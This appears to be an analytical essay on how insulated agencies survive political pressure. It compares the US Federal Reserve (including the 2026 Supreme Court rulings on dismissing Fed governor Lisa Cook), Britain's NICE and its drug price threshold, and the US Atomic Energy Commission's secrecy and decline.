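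If no governor resigns, a president who serves four years can fill two of the seven seats, and so choose two of the 12 people who vote on interest rates. Governors often leave early, which gives presidents more seats to fill. But a president who could dismiss governors at will could replace all seven at once and control a majority of the votes.

The Fed earns interest on the bonds it holds and sets its own budget, so Congress can't close it for a day by withholding money, as it did to the FTC in 1980. But the arrangement depends on an ordinary statute, and in 2015 Congress took part of the Fed's accumulated surplus to help pay for highways. Spindel (2017), in *How Congress Governs the Federal Reserve*, doubts that the Fed would have been "such easy prey" if the public had had a higher opinion of it.

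### Blame in bad times

In *The Myth of Independence*, political scientist Sarah Binder and investment manager Mark Spindel argue that Congress and the Fed depend on each other, and that "independence" is the wrong word for their relationship. The Fed needs political support for unpopular decisions, and Congress needs an institution that can act fast in a crisis and take the blame afterwards. They describe a cycle in which the economy turns down, members of Congress blame the Fed, and Congress then rewrites the law, often giving the Fed more power while also demanding more openness.

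In *Independence and accountability*, Binder and Spindel (2016) collected every bill between 1947 and 2014 that dealt with the Fed's powers, structure or governance. They found 879, from 333 members of Congress. Members introduced more bills when unemployment rose, but inflation made no difference. The bills also leaned more towards limiting the Fed during downturns. Members introduced few bills during the long period of steady growth that began in the mid-1980s.

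Elections seem to matter too. In 2011 and 2012, House Democrats with narrow majorities in their districts were more likely than others to sponsor a bill about the Fed. Senators who faced voters in 2012 were also slightly more likely to do so. Binder and Spindel argue that the attention is so one-sided because low interest rates do not benefit one particular district, so a member can hardly claim credit for them, but any member can blame the Fed for a bad economy.

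A second model uses the number of bills per quarter from 1973 to 2014 to measure how Congress reacts to a single visible decision, a rise in interest rates. The number of bills did not change significantly in the quarter of the rise, but it increased afterwards. If the model has the usual form for such counts, the estimated increase is about 60 per cent. Binder and Spindel also counted stories in *The New York Times* that mentioned the president, the Fed's chair and interest rates together. In their preliminary figures, the sum of inflation and unemployment accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in these counts across presidents' terms, excluding Donald Trump's.

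Visible and painful decisions therefore provoke politicians, as the obscurity argument predicts. But most of these bills were only threats. Introducing a bill takes almost no effort, and a member who mainly wants to avoid blame has little reason to push it through and become responsible for interest rates.

### High interest rates, 1979 to 1982

Paul Volcker became the Fed's chairman in August 1979, when prices were rising by more than 11 per cent a year. In October the Fed began to restrict the growth of the money supply and let short-term interest rates rise as high as this required. The rate at which banks lend to each other overnight rose from about 11 per cent in September 1979 to about 19 per cent in 1981. Rates on new mortgages were above 18 per cent that autumn. Unemployment rose from about 6 per cent in 1979 to 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982.

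Some of the losers were easy to identify. Farmers with large debts blockaded the Fed's headquarters with tractors. Builders who could not sell houses mailed Volcker pieces of timber with demands for lower rates written on them. Representative Henry González proposed impeaching Volcker. In 1982 Senator Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats, introduced a bill to make the Fed lower interest rates, but neither proposal passed.

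In March 1980 Congress enlarged the Fed's powers by extending its reserve requirements to all banks and similar institutions. Two months later it restricted the FTC, which had imposed much smaller losses. Voters were angry about rising prices, and the Fed was at least trying to curb inflation, whereas few people had asked the FTC to limit cereal advertisements. Public attention to inflation probably helped the Fed for a while.

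Binder and Spindel think Volcker's success in reducing inflation depended on political support, whereas the usual explanation is that independence allowed the Fed to impose a cure that politicians would have refused. Volcker told colleagues in 1979 that the Carter administration was ready for "a strong program", and in 1981 another official welcomed the Reagan administration's support. Later that year Volcker warned that public patience might be "extremely limited". In 1982 he said that if the Fed got its decision wrong, "we are going to have legislation next year without a doubt".

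The Fed let rates fall in the second half of 1982. The records show that its officials were thinking about Congress, but they don't show that this changed the decision. Inflation had fallen sharply by then, and in August Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts, which endangered large American banks. Binder and Spindel themselves note that it is hard to know what the Fed would have done without the pressure from Congress. The Fed kept its existence and its powers, and Reagan reappointed Volcker in 1983. Its independence may have survived partly because it changed course before Congress acted.

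### Rescues and audits, 2008 to 2010

The Fed had made borrowing more expensive for almost everyone in 1979, but in 2008 it helped particular companies. It financed the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March and lent $85 billion to the insurer American International Group in September. It also created lending programmes for firms that had never been able to borrow from it, under a clause of the Federal Reserve Act reserved for "unusual and exigent circumstances".

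The Fed did not at first reveal who had borrowed from it. Court cases and then Congress forced it to publish the names, which included Ford, Toyota, Citigroup and large foreign banks. By one count, the loans totaled $1.2 trillion. At a 2011 hearing, a Republican member of Congress from North Carolina asked why the Fed could help giant companies when small businesses in the state could not get a loan from banks they had used for decades.

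The demand to audit the Fed was much older. The Texas Democrat Wright Patman proposed audits 16 times after the Second World War. In 1978 Congress gave its own auditor access to the Fed's books but exempted monetary policy. After the rescues, the Texas Republican Ron Paul gathered more than 300 co-sponsors in the House for a bill to remove the exemption.

The Senate voted on two amendments in 2010, one after the other. Bernie Sanders's amendment, which required a one-time disclosure of the Fed's crisis loans, passed 96 to 0. David Vitter's amendment, which required regular audits of monetary policy, failed 37 to 62, with most Republicans in favour and most Democrats against. Binder and Spindel think the unanimous first vote took support away from the second, since senators could show that they had made the Fed more open without touching interest rates.

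The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed that summer, made these main changes.

| Area | What the act changed |
|---|---|
| Emergency loans | The Fed can no longer rescue a single firm; it needs a programme open to many borrowers and the treasury secretary's approval |
| Secrecy | The Fed must name borrowers after a delay |
| Supervision | The Fed gained authority over large financial companies that are not banks, if a new council judges them important enough |
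| Consumer protection | The Fed lost most of its rule-making to a new bureau |
| Regional banks | Directors who represent commercial banks no longer vote on the bank's president |
| Monetary policy | Audits remain off limits |

Congress enlarged the powers of an agency it blamed for the crisis. Binder and Spindel suggest a cynical reason, that a more powerful Fed is easier to blame for the next crisis, and a simpler one, that no other regulator had the same expertise.

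Most of the restrictions in the table concern loans to companies that anyone could name. Interest rates affect far more people, but a family that loses its home or a worker who loses a job can rarely trace the loss to a single vote by the Fed's committee. This fits part of the obscurity argument. Identifiable winners and losers seem to have been more dangerous to the Fed than visibility alone.

The Fed also voluntarily gave up some of its distance from politics. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, toured colleges, held public meetings and gave television interviews to defend its decisions. In 2014 he told Binder and Spindel that openness had helped in "maintaining the right relationship with Congress".

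### The rulings of June 2026

The latest threat comes from President Trump, who in 2025 repeatedly demanded lower interest rates from the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, and talked of dismissing him. That August the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of claiming each of two homes as her principal residence on mortgage applications in 2021, which can secure a cheaper loan. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, Trump called for Cook to resign. Five days later he announced her dismissal. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook sued and stayed in office while the case continued.

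Meanwhile, Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC because keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, also sued. The Supreme Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The earlier decision had upheld the removal protection of FTC commissioners because the Court thought the agency used no executive power. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies for penalties in the billions. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it. He added that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress, much as Weingast and Moran had argued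 about the FTC in 1983.

Cook won by five votes to four, again in an opinion by Roberts. The government did not dispute that Congress could protect the governors, but claimed that courts could not review the president's reasons for removing a governor, that any concern about a governor's conduct was enough, and that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit. The majority rejected all three claims. It held that "cause" sets a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

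The Court settled the application on the narrower ground that Trump had not explained the evidence to Cook or given Cook a chance to answer it before the dismissal. The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong. It left Trump free to try again, in which case Cook could ask the courts to review the new dismissal.

The two rulings treat the Fed separately because of its history. According to Roberts, the founders protected the First and Second Banks from the president because even a suspicion of political influence over money could do great harm, and the Fed belongs to the same tradition. That tradition is an odd basis for the Fed's security, since a president destroyed the Second Bank. Justice Clarence Thomas also objected that the early banks, unlike the Fed, had no regulatory function.

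Thomas was the only justice to call the Fed's protection unconstitutional, though the distinction may look fragile because only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the other three dissenters mainly thought the Court was deciding too much too early, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

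### After the rulings

By early August the White House had told Cook that Trump was again considering dismissing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In September the Fed raised interest rates, although Trump wanted a cut and had chosen its new chairman, Kevin Warsh. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* that Trump and some advisers blamed the wider committee for the increase.

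On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" into the mortgage allegations and called Cook to a closed White House hearing on 5 November. The inquiry appears designed to supply the procedure the Court had found missing. Cook's lawyers, who describe the mortgage entry as an inadvertent error, called the panel "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). A member of the panel said the hearing had moved to December (The Dispute Index, *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). In early November lawyers for both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit. Later that month Cook declined to appear at the hearing (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

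The Fed has therefore survived and kept its powers, but one governor's independence is still in dispute. The September increase suggests that at least a majority of the 12 voting members did not feel obliged to follow the president.

### Do markets protect the Fed?

Investors can punish interference with a central bank faster than any court can. If a president forces the central bank to cut the overnight rate while prices are rising quickly, people who lend to the government for 30 years expect inflation to reduce the value of their money, so they demand a higher yield. Long-term interest rates, including mortgage rates, then rise, even though the president wanted them to fall.

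On 21 April 2025, Trump called Powell "a major loser". American shares and the dollar fell, and long-term yields rose. The next day Trump denied any intention of firing Powell. New tariffs had already unsettled investors that month, so the remark was not the only cause. Markets moved little when Trump announced Cook's dismissal in August. Investors may have expected the courts to stop it, or may have thought that one governor mattered less than the chairman. If investors assume that interference will fail, they have no reason to sell, so there is no market fall to serve as a warning.

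Markets may also have helped the Fed indirectly, through the Court. In a separate opinion in the Cook case, Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies". He gave this as a reason to settle the question at once, an argument that hardly any other agency could make.

Turkey's experience shows that a government can keep interfering with its central bank despite severe economic damage. In March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the bank's governor two days after it raised interest rates to 19 per cent. The currency lost as much as 15 per cent of its value when trading resumed. The bank still began cutting rates later that year, and official inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022. Erdoğan won re-election the following May, and only then appointed officials who raised rates steeply.

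Populist governments have treated central banks in different ways. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government passed a law in 2011 that weakened the central bank, then amended it because the European Union and the International Monetary Fund would not discuss a loan until it did. In 2013, when the bank governor's term ended, Orbán appointed his economy minister to the job. But in 2021 Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's populist president, signed a law that gave the central bank formal autonomy and its leaders fixed terms. These cases suggest that market reactions and foreign lenders protect a central bank best when the government needs money soon, and that a patient government can get its way through appointments. They do not show how often populists attack central banks.

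### Friends, scapegoats and technical language

Banks have good reasons to support the Fed, since they own its regional branches and lose money when inflation is unpredictable. But their support was a liability in 2010, when critics on the left and right accused the Fed of rescuing Wall Street first. Jackson had made a similar charge against the Second Bank. Support from finance may win over legislators in quiet times, but it hardly explains how the Fed survived periods when the public hated banks.

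The Fed's usefulness as a scapegoat explains more about its survival. William McChesney Martin, the Fed's chairman in 1964, told Congress that it was "able to blame us if it goes wrong". Members would lose this advantage if they took control of interest rates. This fits the many threats and few serious restrictions since 1947. It fits Trump less well, because he has kept trying to gain control of the Fed even though that would make him responsible for the results. Perhaps voters already blame presidents for the economy, so a president gains less from the Fed's independence than a member of Congress does.

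Technical language also gives some cover. After October 1979 the Fed could say that it was controlling the money supply and that the market was setting interest rates. In 1996 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned colleagues of trouble if their 2 per cent inflation target "gets out of this room". He thought that unelected officials had no right to make such a basic choice for society and that Congress might rewrite their instructions if they tried. He was deliberately relying on obscurity. Yet the Fed announced the target in 2012, after judging that politicians would accept it, and its independence did not suffer. The Fed had hidden the reasoning behind its decisions more than their effects, which anyone with a mortgage could see.

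### What another agency could copy

Most of the Fed's protections would be weaker in another American agency, as the table shows.

| Protection | Could another US agency have it? |
|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Not if it uses executive power, unless the Court accepts a comparable founding-era precedent |
| Long, staggered terms | Yes, but a president who can dismiss members at will can end their terms early |
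| Its own income | Yes, through fees or levies, though Congress can reduce it |
| Voters from regional bodies | Only if the members outside the president's control do not use executive power |
| Fear of market turmoil | Only if investors lose money at once when politicians interfere |
| Usefulness as a scapegoat | Yes, if politicians want the result but not the responsibility |

Without removal protection, the end date of a term is only "a ceiling" on an official's time in office, according to a footnote in the Cook opinion, because the president can dismiss the official sooner. According to another footnote, Congress can't get around the Slaughter ruling simply by giving unrelated regulatory work to the Fed. The Supreme Court upheld the Fed's present structure but did not approve "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy".

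Congress copied the Fed's independent funding in 2010 when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over consumer rules from the Fed and draws its budget from the Fed's earnings. The Supreme Court ended the removal protection of the bureau's director in 2020 but upheld its funding in 2024. In 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, ordered staff to stop most work and declined the next payment from the Fed. Congress also cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. An independent income helps protect an agency from a legislature that forgets or refuses to pay, but it does little when the person in charge of the agency does not want the money.

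Countries with other constitutions have more freedom to protect officials from dismissal. In the United States, the Supreme Court left one small opening for such protection in the Slaughter case, noting that not every office Congress creates exercises executive power. Members of a body that only investigates and informs Congress might therefore still be protected. The Office of Technology Assessment was a body of that kind, and Congress closed it by ending its funding.

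## Britain's drug appraisal body, NICE

Losses caused by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) are easier to trace than losses from higher interest rates. When NICE refuses a drug, patients with the disease know at once what they have lost. NICE has made such decisions since 1999 and still judges most new medicines. But ministers have several times paid for treatments it refused, and in 2026 they took the power to set the price limit it applies.

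A Labour government set up NICE because local health authorities were making different choices about the same drugs. The National Health Service (NHS) in England must by law fund the medicines that NICE recommends in its formal appraisals. Regulations forbid ministers to direct the substance of its guidance. Until 2026 ministers also had no power over its procedures, according to *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), a consultation document from the Department of Health and Social Care. In other respects NICE has much less protection than the Federal Reserve, because ministers appoint its chair and provide most of its money.

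### How a drug fails

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well they live. A year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. NICE divides the extra cost of a new drug by the extra QALYs it provides compared with current care. From the early 2000s until 2026, NICE normally considered a drug good value if this came to no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

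The figures below describe an invented cancer drug.

| Per patient | Current care | New drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £10,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 |
| Remaining life | 1.5 years | 2 years | 0.5 years |
| Quality of life, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| QALYs | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The drug costs £30,000 more and adds 0.4 QALYs, so each extra QALY costs £75,000 and the drug fails. At £30,000 per QALY, the NHS would pay only £12,000 more than it pays now. The threshold also limits prices, because the company could still win approval by cutting its price by £18,000 a patient. Companies often offer confidential discounts after a first refusal.

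NICE has a limit because money spent on a new drug cannot be spent on other patients. In 2015 health economists led by Karl Claxton at the University of York estimated that the NHS produces an extra QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. If that is right, when the NHS buys a drug at £30,000 per QALY, other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one the drug provides. Other economists dispute the estimate, but any fixed budget involves some loss of this kind. Patients who are refused a drug can appear on television, but if the NHS bought it, patients who waited longer for a hip operation as a result would never find out why.

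For very rare diseases, NICE can go above the limit and accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies have few patients from whom to recover their costs.

### Herceptin and the kidney cancer drugs

The first major newspaper campaign began before NICE had reached a decision. In 2005 trials found that Herceptin, which NICE had already approved for advanced breast cancer, roughly halved the risk that an early form of the disease would return. The drug was not yet licensed for that use, so local NHS trusts had to decide whether to pay about £20,000 a patient, and several refused. Women took their cases to the press and the courts.

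In October 2005 the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told NHS trusts not to refuse Herceptin on cost alone. The following April the Court of Appeal ruled that Swindon's trust had acted unlawfully in refusing it to Ann Marie Rogers. NICE recommended the drug that summer after finding that it met the usual threshold for value for money. The affair therefore did not test the threshold, but patients and companies learned from it that a minister would respond to publicity. NICE also introduced a faster procedure for appraising single drugs.

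The threshold itself came under attack in August 2008, when NICE published draft advice against four drugs for advanced kidney cancer. Its academic assessors had estimated the cost per QALY at about £71,000 for sunitinib and about £171,000 for bevacizumab. Cancer specialists condemned the advice in the press, and patients said they had no good alternative.

The government had already asked its national cancer director, Mike Richards, to review the treatment of patients who bought drugs the NHS would not supply. Richards reported that November, and NICE then wrote special rules for life-extending drugs given to patients near death. From January 2009 its committees could give extra weight to a treatment if patients would normally live less than two years without it, it added at least three months, and few people needed it. In practice this raised the limit to about £50,000 per QALY.

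The invented drug could qualify because its patients live for 18 months without it and six months longer with it. The NHS would now pay £20,000 extra instead of £12,000, so the company would need to cut its price by £10,000. NICE approved sunitinib as a first treatment in March 2009 and refused the other three drugs that August. It had kept control of each decision by giving up the principle that a QALY is worth the same whoever receives it.

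### The Cancer Drugs Fund

Before the 2010 election, the Conservatives promised to pay for cancer drugs that the NHS refused to fund. As the larger party in the new coalition, they set up the Cancer Drugs Fund for England, with £200 million a year from April 2011. Doctors could apply to the fund for drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet appraised. Ministers also planned to replace NICE's yes-or-no verdicts with negotiated prices from 2014, but abandoned the idea.

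The fund had little power to refuse, and companies had less reason to lower their prices for NICE if the fund would pay anyway. Its spending reached £416 million in 2014–15. The following year the NHS began removing drugs from the list, which produced the kind of headlines the fund was supposed to prevent. By March 2016 the fund had cost £1.27 billion.

In 2017 Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues published an evaluation in Annals of Oncology of the 47 drug uses that the Cancer Drugs Fund covered in January 2015. They relied on trial results because the fund had collected too little data on its own patients to show what they had gained. Trials had found a statistically significant gain in survival for only 18 of the uses, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Some of the other drugs may have prolonged life without a trial having shown it, but the figures give little support to the idea that NICE had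 been refusing drugs of great value.

In July 2016, six years after ministers took over the most unpopular refusals, the government handed most of those decisions back to NICE by giving it control over which drugs entered the fund. The fund now pays temporarily for promising drugs while researchers collect better evidence, and covers newly recommended ones until routine funding begins.

### The price agreement with the United States

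The next challenge came mainly from drug companies and the US government. Companies that sell branded medicines to the NHS repay part of the revenue under a national rebate scheme. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), the industry asked for changes worth about £2.5 billion a year. Ministers offered £1 billion over three years, which the companies refused. Wes Streeting, the health secretary at the time, said patients would not be "ripped off".

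President Trump threatened new tariffs on British drug exports to the United States, which were worth at least £5 billion a year. The two governments agreed on the outline of a deal on 1 December 2025, which the US trade representative's office (USTR) announced in *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* (2025). USTR published the full text in April 2026 as *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026).

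Britain agreed to raise NICE's standard range to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY and to adopt a new way of scoring quality of life. It promised to pay 25 per cent more for new medicines, to cap the main rebate at 15 per cent, and to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of national income by 2036. It is not allowed to offset the higher prices with stricter limits on use or bigger discounts. In return, the United States will exempt British medicines from new tariffs until January 2029, as long as the large British companies keep to their own pricing agreements with Washington. Ministers from both countries will review progress every year, and either side can withdraw with six months' notice.

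The Bureau of Investigative Journalism points out that the higher threshold and the rebate cap closely match long-standing demands of PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby. Tariffs gave the US government a way to obtain these terms, though the match doesn't prove that PhRMA dictated them.

The new threshold may not be enough for Britain to keep its promises. The top of the range rose by only 17 per cent, so the NHS would pay £14,000 extra for the hypothetical drug instead of £12,000. *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* (2026), an article from the BMJ's publisher, BMJ Group, warns that Britain may need further price rises to reach its spending targets.

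### Who sets the threshold

Ministers had promised the Americans a threshold that, under British law, was NICE's to set. They therefore proposed regulations that would let the health secretary set it. DHSC argued that an elected government should decide the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. It also wanted the threshold to reflect industrial policy, growth and investment. NICE (2025) told its board that the change clarified "the status quo", with ministers responsible for the medicines budget and NICE for methods. That understates the change, since DHSC acknowledged that ministers had no power to direct NICE on the threshold.

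DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises the 203 responses to the department's consultation. Many people opposed the power altogether, and their most common worry was political interference. Several respondents, especially businesses, wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. Three-quarters objected to a second proposal, that NICE should no longer have to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction. The government went ahead with both proposals, but limited the power to appraisals of medicines and of treatments for very rare diseases. Ministers can lower the threshold as well as raise it, according to the UK government's impact assessment.

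The regulations needed no vote. Like a list of base closures in the United States, they took effect unless the legislature objected. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records what followed:

- **2 March:** The government signed the regulations.
- **17 March:** A House of Lords committee criticised the government for explaining them poorly.
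- **24 March:** They came into force.
- **15 April:** A joint committee of both chambers reported an "unusual or unexpected use" of ministers' powers.
- **27 April:** The period for objections ended.
- **29 April:** The remaining motions against them lapsed with the parliamentary session.

Only 38 members of the House of Commons signed the motion to annul them (UK Parliament, *EDM (Early Day Motion) 3139*, 2026). A motion in June to revoke them had 18 signatures (UK Parliament, 2026). That month, patient campaigners announced on a fundraising page that they were taking the government to court (Just Treatment, *Resist Trump's NHS attack*, 2026).

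### The position at the end of 2026

The new threshold took effect on 31 March. Two days later the government celebrated the first approvals under it, for a brain cancer drug and a drug for a rare stomach cancer, in *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). Ministers, who had long left NICE to announce refusals, were now taking credit for its approvals.

In September NICE accepted Enhertu, a drug for an incurable form of breast cancer, having refused it two years earlier as too expensive. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) reports that about 1,000 patients in England could benefit. In trials, patients on Enhertu lived around seven months longer than those on standard chemotherapy. Charities, celebrities and some members of Parliament had campaigned for the drug, and women in Scotland had been able to get it since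 2023. NICE attributed its decision to the higher threshold and the new quality-of-life scores, which tend to favour drugs that lengthen life over those that only improve it. The campaign may have helped keep the drug under consideration, but in this case ministers did not need to overrule anyone.

NICE continues to refuse or delay other well-known drugs. It rejected two Alzheimer's treatments, donanemab and lecanemab, and their makers were still negotiating with NICE in July (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*).

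Estimates of the likely gains vary by source. NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it appraises, about 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five. In November, the British drug industry's association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, according to *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026). That figure leaves out patients who lose other care. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, argues that more of the NHS budget will go to treatments that produce less health per pound. The change may also raise costs well beyond the few extra approvals, because a company whose drug would have been approved anyway can now ask for a higher price.

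The government has refused to publish its detailed assessment of the deal, saying publication would harm trade relations. On 15 September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate whether the deal was good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

### What politicians took and what they left

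NICE's history suggests that an insulated body can survive highly visible and painful decisions if elected politicians take over the few that cause the most trouble and leave the body to handle the routine ones and most of the method.

| Episode | What politicians did | What stayed with NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Herceptin, 2005–06 | Told trusts not to refuse it on cost alone | The formal appraisal |
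| Kidney cancer drugs, 2008–09 | Ordered a review that led to easier rules for dying patients | Writing those rules and applying them |
| Cancer Drugs Fund, 2010–16 | Paid for refused drugs from a separate budget | Its published verdicts |
| Threshold, 2026 | Took the power to set the standard price limit | Other methods and the verdict on each drug |

The first three episodes fit the obscurity argument fairly well, since politicians intervened after decisions about identifiable patients reached the front pages. Yet NICE has survived more than 25 years of such publicity with most of its powers, whereas the American Medicare board, which critics called a "death panel", never made a decision. Party control explains little, because both Labour governments and a Conservative-led one intervened.

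NICE may have survived because it is useful to ministers, rather than because of political intervention. A government with a fixed health budget needs somebody to refuse drugs, and without NICE ministers would have to do it themselves. In 2010 the coalition kept NICE while closing or absorbing many other public bodies. But NICE's usefulness and the interventions work together, because ministers can tolerate a body that usually refuses drugs on their behalf if they have a way to approve one when refusal becomes too politically damaging.

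The Cancer Drugs Fund was wasteful, but it did less damage to NICE's independence than the 2026 change. NICE could still publish its judgement that a drug was poor value. Because the fund had a separate budget, auditors and researchers could calculate the cost of ignoring that judgement, and the government eventually reformed the fund. Under the new arrangement, NICE itself approves drugs it would once have refused, and the higher cost is absorbed into the general NHS budget, where it is hard to identify.

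Ministers have a good democratic argument for setting the threshold. Medical evidence can establish how much longer a drug keeps people alive, but not how much the country should pay for the extra time. In its annual report, NICE (2026) now describes the threshold as the government's choice, which independent committees apply. That division would be easier to defend if voters could see what the choice costs, and if ministers had not made it partly in exchange for lower tariffs. NICE remains free to judge the evidence on each drug, but it no longer controls the threshold that decides the closest and most disputed cases.

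## The Atomic Energy Commission and the limits of secrecy

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the country's nuclear weapons programme in January 1947. It made the material for atomic bombs, tested the bombs and later licensed civilian reactors. Unlike NICE, which publishes its reasons for refusing a drug, the AEC worked under a law that made it a crime to reveal much of what it did. Congress still abolished the AEC in 1974, which suggests that keeping decisions out of sight does not reliably protect an agency.

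### One agency and one committee

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Under it, the president nominated five commissioners for the Senate to confirm, and chose one as chairman. They were civilians, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The government owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly every plant that produced it. Information about making bombs or using this material for power was secret from the start unless the commission released it.

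Congress kept its own access through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The AEC had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed". The committee received bills on atomic energy and could also send legislation to both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do. *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a critical history in the trade magazine POWER, argues that Congress first made the AEC too independent and then made things worse by inserting itself into the executive's work.

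This arrangement limited attention, partly because reporters could not get documents. There was no private nuclear industry, so there were no company licences at stake and no local hearings to attend. Legislators outside the committee could not easily check any doubts they had about the programme. Committee members also served for a very long time. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, who were writing reactor bills in the mid-1950s, were still on the membership list that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) published in the AEC's last year. That same year Congress passed a bill requiring the committee's members to report annually to their own chambers. The AEC did not object, but thought the committee already received ample information. The bill's sponsors presumably wanted the rest of Congress to be better informed.

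### Fallout

The commission could keep a bomb's design secret, but not its fallout, which foreign scientists could measure for themselves. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was far more powerful than the bomb's designers expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew came home ill.

Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe how the risks of radiation went from a topic among scientists to front-page news. Scientists disagreed openly about the danger of small doses from fallout, and it became clear that they knew little about it. The AEC tightened its exposure limits from 1961. It had let licensees dump low-level radioactive waste in the ocean for more than a decade before people, alarmed by the fallout dispute, began to protest. Protesters also helped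 stop two proposed reactors, one in the middle of New York City and one near California's San Andreas fault.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but American tests continued underground. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) traces how public concern about nuclear weapons then declined, though the weapons remained as dangerous as before. People seem to have reacted more to fallout that could reach their own children than to the overall danger of the weapons.

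### Private reactors and a withheld report

By 1954 American officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake them in civilian nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors and gave them access to technical data that had been secret. It also left the AEC to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry at birth.

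Licensing gave outsiders decisions they could contest. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor called a fast breeder within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported privately that nobody knew enough to be confident the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the commission had not decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's doubts.

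The Joint Committee asked for the report. The AEC offered it only if the committee would keep it confidential, and the committee refused. Michigan's governor also asked for a copy and did not get one. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one.

After the AEC withheld a report by the safety panel, Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the panel permanent, required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications and ordered a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor.

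Few people used the new hearings at first. According to Walker and Wellock, press coverage of nuclear power was overwhelmingly favourable, and so were the few opinion polls. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why there was so little controversy in these years, since most Americans who had a view of the peaceful uses of atomic energy approved of them.

### Disputes over heat, radiation and the environment

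Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. More communities had a proposed reactor nearby, and environmental groups were gaining members and influence.

The first big argument was about waste heat. Nuclear plants discharge more of it into rivers and lakes than coal plants do, and it can harm fish. The AEC said it could legally regulate only radiation, and federal courts agreed. But in January 1969 *Sports Illustrated* accused the agency of letting power companies overheat the nation's waterways. Walker and Wellock call the article distorted, but they think the dispute moved environmentalists from ambivalence to open opposition.

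Later that year John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that the AEC's radiation limits were far too loose. They estimated that if every American received the permitted dose, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The AEC answered that the whole country could not receive a dose calculated for someone standing at a plant's fence all year. Most radiation experts agreed with the AEC, and most plants released less than 3 per cent of what the rules allowed. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed cutting the permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

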